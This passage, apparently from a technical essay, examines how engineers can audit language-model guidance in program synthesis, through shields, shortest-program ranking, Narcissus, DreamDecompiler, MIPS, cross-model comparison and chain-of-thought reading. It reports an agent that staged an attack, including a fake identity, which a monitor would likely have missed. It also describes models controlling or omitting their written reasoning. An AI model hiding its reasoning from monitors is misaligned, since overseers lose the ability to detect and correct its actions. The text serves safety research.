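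Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios show how late a check on effects might stop an attack. They divide the path to an attack into five stages, beginning with research on an outside party, and the first two stages have no effects outside the test. A check could still stop the agent at the third stage, when it creates a fake identity, provided the check detected that the identity was fake and did not rely on the agent's own account of what it was doing. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

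Some sequences of steps lead to a poor result even though no single step breaks a rule. In VIBench, for example, the agents stayed with one provider across unrelated files. An invariant would exclude that result only if someone had thought to limit a project's dependence on one provider.

If an invariant is available, a frozen program can enforce it while the network keeps writing new programs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a synthesised program used as a safety shield, which takes over when a learning agent chooses an action that may lead to an unsafe region. For the tank, the shield could block any command that would leave the inlet open with the outlet shut. The engineer would need to review only the shield to trust the pressure limit, as long as the valves work and no new program can bypass or rewrite the shield.

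## Making the guidance readable or less influential

A frozen program or a shield limits what the guidance model can do after the review, but the model may still have chosen the program. Designers can reduce the model's influence on that choice or try to make the basis for the choice readable. The methods that remove the most influence work only in small programming languages, while those that work with any language model leave the choice to the model.

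### Choosing the shortest passing program

Suppose the engineer ignores the order in which the network proposed the valve rules, collects all 145 single-comparison rules that pass the four cases, and keeps those with the shortest description. A rule about one quantity is shorter than a rule about the difference between two, so 91 rules remain:

| Quantity | Thresholds that pass | Rules |
|---|---|---|
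| First reading | 60–69 | 10 |
| Middle reading | 62–77 | 16 |
| Last reading | 65–84 | 20 |
| Highest reading | 65–84 | 20 |
| Lowest reading | 60–69 | 10 |
| Mean | 63–77 | 15 |

The ranking eliminates "rise above 10" and its fault, since all 91 remaining rules shut the valve at a steady 95. It doesn't settle how to handle spikes, because "last reading above 80" and "highest reading above 80" are equally short. The ranking reduces the choice left open only from 7.2 bits to 6.5.

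The engineer could also treat round numbers as shorter and keep only thresholds that are multiples of ten. That leaves eight rules, or 3 bits of choice. Only two of them, "highest reading above 70" and "highest reading above 80", shut the valve whenever any reading exceeds 80. A written tie-break can remove the network's influence completely by picking one of the eight, but shortness gives no reason to pick one of the two safe rules.

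A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. If the valve language had no word for "highest", the engineer would need three comparisons joined by "or", and "last reading" would rank higher. A system that learns its own library, as DreamCoder does, changes these lengths as it runs. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth, 2024) illustrates this with the program *f*(*f*(*n*)), which has three components. Once the library contains a function *g* that applies *f* twice, the program can be written as *g*(*n*), which has two. If the valve library gained a function "rise" for the last reading minus the first, "rise above 10" would become as short as "last reading above 80", and the fault at a steady 95 would be back among the candidates. The engineer can prevent such changes by fixing the language before ranking anything.

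A preference for short programs does reliably exclude programs that simply contain the example answers, as long as there are more than a handful of examples. As Palmarini and colleagues point out, such a program will meet any specification made of examples. But it is long, so the ranking rejects it.

The main drawback is search time, because the engineer has to find every passing program before ranking them all. If time runs out first, the network again affects which programs are ranked.

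### Replacing the live network with counts

A designer who can't do without guidance can still stop the network from taking part in the search. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *NARCISSUS*, describe a synthesiser that consults a language model once, before the search begins, and afterwards relies on counting. It works as follows:

1. The language model receives the specification and the grammar (the rules of the target language) and writes a number of programs, for example 25.
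2. Narcissus parses these proposals into trees and replaces any part that the grammar does not allow with a gap.
3. It adds fragments that recur in the proposals to the grammar, so that the search can insert each of them in one step.
4. A conventional search builds programs piece by piece. It scores each possible next piece against the stored proposals, and returns the first program that meets the specification.

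The score of a piece is the sum of four numbers. The first is the share of proposals that use the piece in the same position, among those that match the program built so far on the path from its root. The second is the share of all proposals that contain the piece anywhere. The third is at most 1 and is higher when the program's size is close to that of the proposals. The fourth is a constant, which Hinnerichs and colleagues set to 1, so even a piece that no proposal contains has a positive score.

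Suppose that of 25 proposed valve rules, 20 use the last reading, 4 the highest and 1 the mean. Leaving the added fragments aside, and with a size term of 1 for every option, the scores for the six plain quantities are:

| Next piece | Same position | Anywhere | Size and constant | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | 3.60 | 26% |
| Highest | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2 | 2.32 | 17% |
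| Mean | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 | 2.08 | 15% |
| First, middle or lowest | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 14% each |

The last column applies to the version of the search that draws pieces at random in proportion to their scores. The language model wrote "last" 80% of the time and never wrote "lowest", so the counts preserve its preference but make it much weaker.

The constant matters most when the proposals are bad. Earlier systems scored each piece by its overall frequency in the proposals, so pieces that no proposal used ranked too low to be tried. On 587 bit-string manipulation tasks, the language model's proposals solved only about 1%. Unguided search solved 302 of the tasks, two searches guided by plain frequencies solved 57 and 102, and Narcissus solved 350. On 100 ARC visual puzzles, where the grammar has 320 rules, Narcissus solved 40. The raw proposals that fit the grammar solved 13, unguided search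 solved 4, and the frequency-guided searches solved 10 and 12. Sending failed programs back to the language model for correction helped much less, adding only one solution on 160 related puzzles.

The language model now influences the search through a small set of stored texts, which a reviewer can inspect. Anyone can see that the search tried "last" early because 20 of 25 proposals used it. Without access to the model, they can also delete those 20 proposals, run the search again and see whether the result changes. The table doesn't explain why the model wrote "last" 20 times. Hinnerichs and colleagues have published their stored proposals, so outsiders can run these checks on their experiments.

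Narcissus also leaves two earlier problems in place. It stops at the first passing program, so the counts still affect which valve rule the engineer gets. The search may also hit its limit of a million programs or 300 seconds before it gets to a piece that it could reach. One of the two search methods keeps only the 1,000 best candidates, and Hinnerichs and colleagues acknowledge that it can lose the solution if the early scores are misleading. An engineer could reduce both problems by letting the search continue after the first success and applying a written ranking to everything it finds.

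### Turning a network's knowledge into code

The counts in Narcissus show what a network proposed, but not what it has learned. Two other methods try to express some of that knowledge as code.

DreamDecompiler, the system that Palmarini and colleagues built, is a modified DreamCoder. The original adds a function to its library if this shortens the programs it has already found. DreamDecompiler instead uses the search network's probabilities to decide which functions would be most useful. For a function *f* that occurs *n* times in a program *ρ*, the benefit of having *f* ready-made is

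*n* · log *q*(*f*) / log *q*(*ρ*),

where *q* is the probability that the network gives to writing each of them. If the network writes a certain program with a probability of one in a million, and one function inside it with a probability of one in a thousand, the benefit is 1/2, since the function accounts for half of the difficulty on a logarithmic scale. The better of the two versions of the system adds up these benefits over the stored solutions. It gives more weight to functions and solutions that the network already considers likely.

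This helped the system learn faster in four of six domains, including list processing and drawing. Its lead over DreamCoder on new tasks peaked at 13.25% in list processing and at over 17% in the other three domains. The lead was greatest in the middle of training and then narrowed, which suggests that the network's knowledge is most useful while there are few solved examples to learn from. There was little difference in text editing. These results come from three runs per system.

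The new functions are ordinary code that people can read, but the code doesn't show why the network favoured them. DreamDecompiler also gives the network more influence than it had before. If the network often uses the rise from the first value to the last, DreamDecompiler may make that calculation a library function, which makes rules about rises shorter and easier to find. Palmarini and colleagues wanted faster learning and did not set out to make the system safer.

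Their mathematics does suggest a way to audit this influence. When every component has the same probability, the score reduces to a function's size multiplied by a weighted count of its uses, which is similar to DreamCoder's compression objective. A reviewer could compute the ranking once with the network's probabilities and once with equal ones. If a function ranks highly only in the first list, its high rank is due to the network.

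Much of what the network has learned is not extracted. The candidates come only from programs that the system has already found, so a function that the network would favour cannot be selected if it appears in none of them. The system also trains a new network after each change to the library, so a network still guides the search.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) are more ambitious. In *Opening the AI black box*, they try to convert an entire trained network into a Python program. Their method, MIPS, starts with a small recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS simplifies the weights without changing what the network does. It then groups the hidden states into clusters and works out which bits or whole numbers the clusters represent. This turns the network into lookup tables, and a search then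 finds short formulas that reproduce them.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. For binary addition, it recovered the method children learn at school, with a variable for the carried digit. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, not just those in the tests.

Python code extracted from a network can be hard to understand. To add up the last five numbers in a list, one extracted program starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and mixes them in five equations. Another stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both give the right sums, but only the second makes it obvious why. The second is clearer because MIPS simplified the network's weights before extracting it.

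The benchmark includes only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to turn a working network into a program. Sometimes noise left a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and no short formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network relied on continuous quantities that don't form clusters. MIPS also failed to extract the running maximum, the operation behind "highest reading".

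These networks were tiny, with hidden states of at most 81 numbers, and they performed the tasks themselves instead of guiding a search. If someone could extract a program from a guidance model in the same way, that program would specify the search order, and premise 4 of the relocation argument would no longer hold. Michaud and colleagues describe their work as a modest first attempt and leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future research.

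### Comparing differently trained models

An engineer who can't inspect the guidance model can ask a second model to write its own valve rule, then look for an input for which the two rules give different outputs. The engineer should compare outputs rather than code, because the code may differ for unimportant reasons. In the Narcissus experiments, for example, GPT-4o's proposals for text-editing tasks were about three times as long as DeepSeek's.

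How much this comparison helps depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose the first model writes a faulty rule in 10% of cases. If the second model is equally prone to the fault but errs independently, it will share the fault in 10% of those cases, and the comparison will expose the other 90%. If it shares the fault in 60% of those cases, the comparison will expose only 40%. Agreement between models is weak evidence unless someone has measured how often they share faults.

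Michaud and colleagues published figures that give a rough measure of how often two very different methods fail on the same tasks. Of the 62 tasks, MIPS failed on 30, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 32, and both failed on 19. That overlap is only slightly more than the 15 or 16 tasks expected if the failures were independent. Together the two methods solved 43 tasks, well above the 32 that MIPS, the better of the two, solved by itself. But GPT-4 Turbo dates from before 2025, and the count includes every shared failure, whereas a comparison of the two methods would miss only those where both had the same fault.

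Language models resemble each other much more than they resemble MIPS, since they learn from similar text and code. For example, comparing programs from the eight models that Twist and colleagues tested would have revealed no disagreement about Rust, because none of them used it. A second language model is least likely to expose faults that come from common habits in public code.

An engineer can measure how much two models' errors overlap by taking 100 tasks with known answers that the first model gets wrong and counting how often the second gives the same wrong output. If the language is small enough, an unguided search provides a more independent comparison because it shares no training data with either model. When the candidates disagree, someone still has to decide which one is right. A majority vote among three language models would favour any mistake that two of them share.

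### Reading the model's own reasoning

All of these methods leave the guidance model itself unexamined. Researchers can also study it directly, by analyzing its internal activity or by reading its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. MIPS shows how far analyzing internal activity can go in a very small network. In large networks, the results are more like the political feature that researchers found in DeepSeek-R1, which helps explain one tendency but not the rest of the model's choices.

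A chain of thought is much easier to read. If the model writes that it chose the last reading because it is the most recent, the engineer appears to have the missing reason. Whether this is the real reason depends on how closely the text matches the computation. The model may have reached its choice without writing down the steps, or it may be able to adjust what the text reveals.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) provided encouraging evidence on the second possibility, reporting that the leading models had little ability to control their written reasoning. The outlook was worse by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better text prediction during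 initial training and some changes to the network's design improved the unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase the control. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Tests of new models before their release support the same conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and urges all the leading companies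 to publish this relationship for their own models.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not been altered this way. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, since doing so might teach the model to fool that monitor. Still, text can be informative about an answer without giving the true cause. If a chain of thought mentions the most recent reading exactly when the model goes on to write "last", it predicts the rule perfectly, even if something else led the model to choose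 that rule.

An engineer can safely use a model's written reasoning as a list of things to check. If the reasoning includes the claim that pressure in a pipe only rises, the engineer can look at the pressure log. If the log shows a spike that subsided, the rule needs another test, whether or not the assumption influenced the model. It is risky to be reassured when the reasoning contains no dubious assumptions, because the model may have relied on an assumption that isn't in the text.

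### The glass-box objection

Given these difficulties, readable guidance may not be possible at all. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025), a forum post labelled as intuitive speculation, argues that capable learners become complex however simply they start. It suggests that a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence may well exist, but that it will learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. Language models are an example, since fairly simple training code produces a complex model.

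Wyeth also argues from information theory. If understanding something means compressing it, a learner that understands a lot will hold highly compressed knowledge, and data that can't be compressed further look random. The post cites a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg as mathematical support.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

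The proof uses a program that runs a given predictor *p* on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction. If *p* always predicts 0, for example, the program writes 1, 1, 1 and so on. The predictor is wrong about every symbol, and the program is only a small fixed amount longer than *p*. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that succeeds on all sequences up to a high complexity can't be simple.

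Wyeth applies this to language models, which can pick up new patterns from the text in a prompt. The trained model, rather than the short training algorithm, does this learning, and it is as complicated as one would expect from the theorem.

However, other results in the same paper limit how far the theorem applies to practical systems. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose first *n* symbols take fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each and copies the first one that agrees with the sequence so far. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor. The short predictor is too slow to use, since after 100 symbols it would need up to about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps for its next prediction. A practical learner may well have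 to be complicated to be fast, but that is a different claim, supported more by experience with neural networks than by this theorem.

A predictor can also be complex without being opaque. To prove that predictors of complexity only slightly above *n* are enough, Legg constructs one from a short piece of code and a very large number, which contains nearly all the complexity. The number counts the programs of up to *n* bits that keep producing output forever. A reader can follow every step of the predictor and know exactly what the number means, although nobody has a general way to check its value.

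The replies to Wyeth's post mostly accept that learned knowledge will be complicated, but disagree about the reason and the consequences. One commenter attributes the complexity to the world, since a system has to store facts such as "tires are usually black" somewhere, and a learning algorithm has to acquire any that people don't write into the source code. Another thinks that programs with a transparent structure are achievable, but warns that even very simple systems can behave unpredictably. A third argues that a well-understood design can at least exclude particular failures, though safety requires excluding all of them. Wyeth concludes that elegance alone does not make an AI safe, but that a deeper understanding of intelligence could still lead to somewhat simpler and hopefully much safer algorithms.

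None of this shows that good guidance for program synthesis must be opaque. Legg's theorem applies to a predictor that must succeed on every sequence up to some complexity, whereas a guidance model only has to rank a suitable program early for the tasks people actually set. It can make some mistakes, because the check rejects programs that fail. The counts in Narcissus are simple enough to recompute by hand, and they guided the search well in five domains. A reviewer also doesn't need to understand all of the guidance. Even if a table had a billion entries, it would take only a minute to read the few that put "last" ahead of "highest".

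The objection is more convincing as a forecast about guidance for open-ended programming, where useful suggestions draw on a vast number of facts about software and what people want. So far, readable methods get that knowledge from a network. Narcissus depends on a language model for its proposals, and DreamDecompiler uses the network that guides its search to decide which functions to add. MIPS no longer needs the network once it has extracted a program, but this only works for networks that are tiny by current standards.
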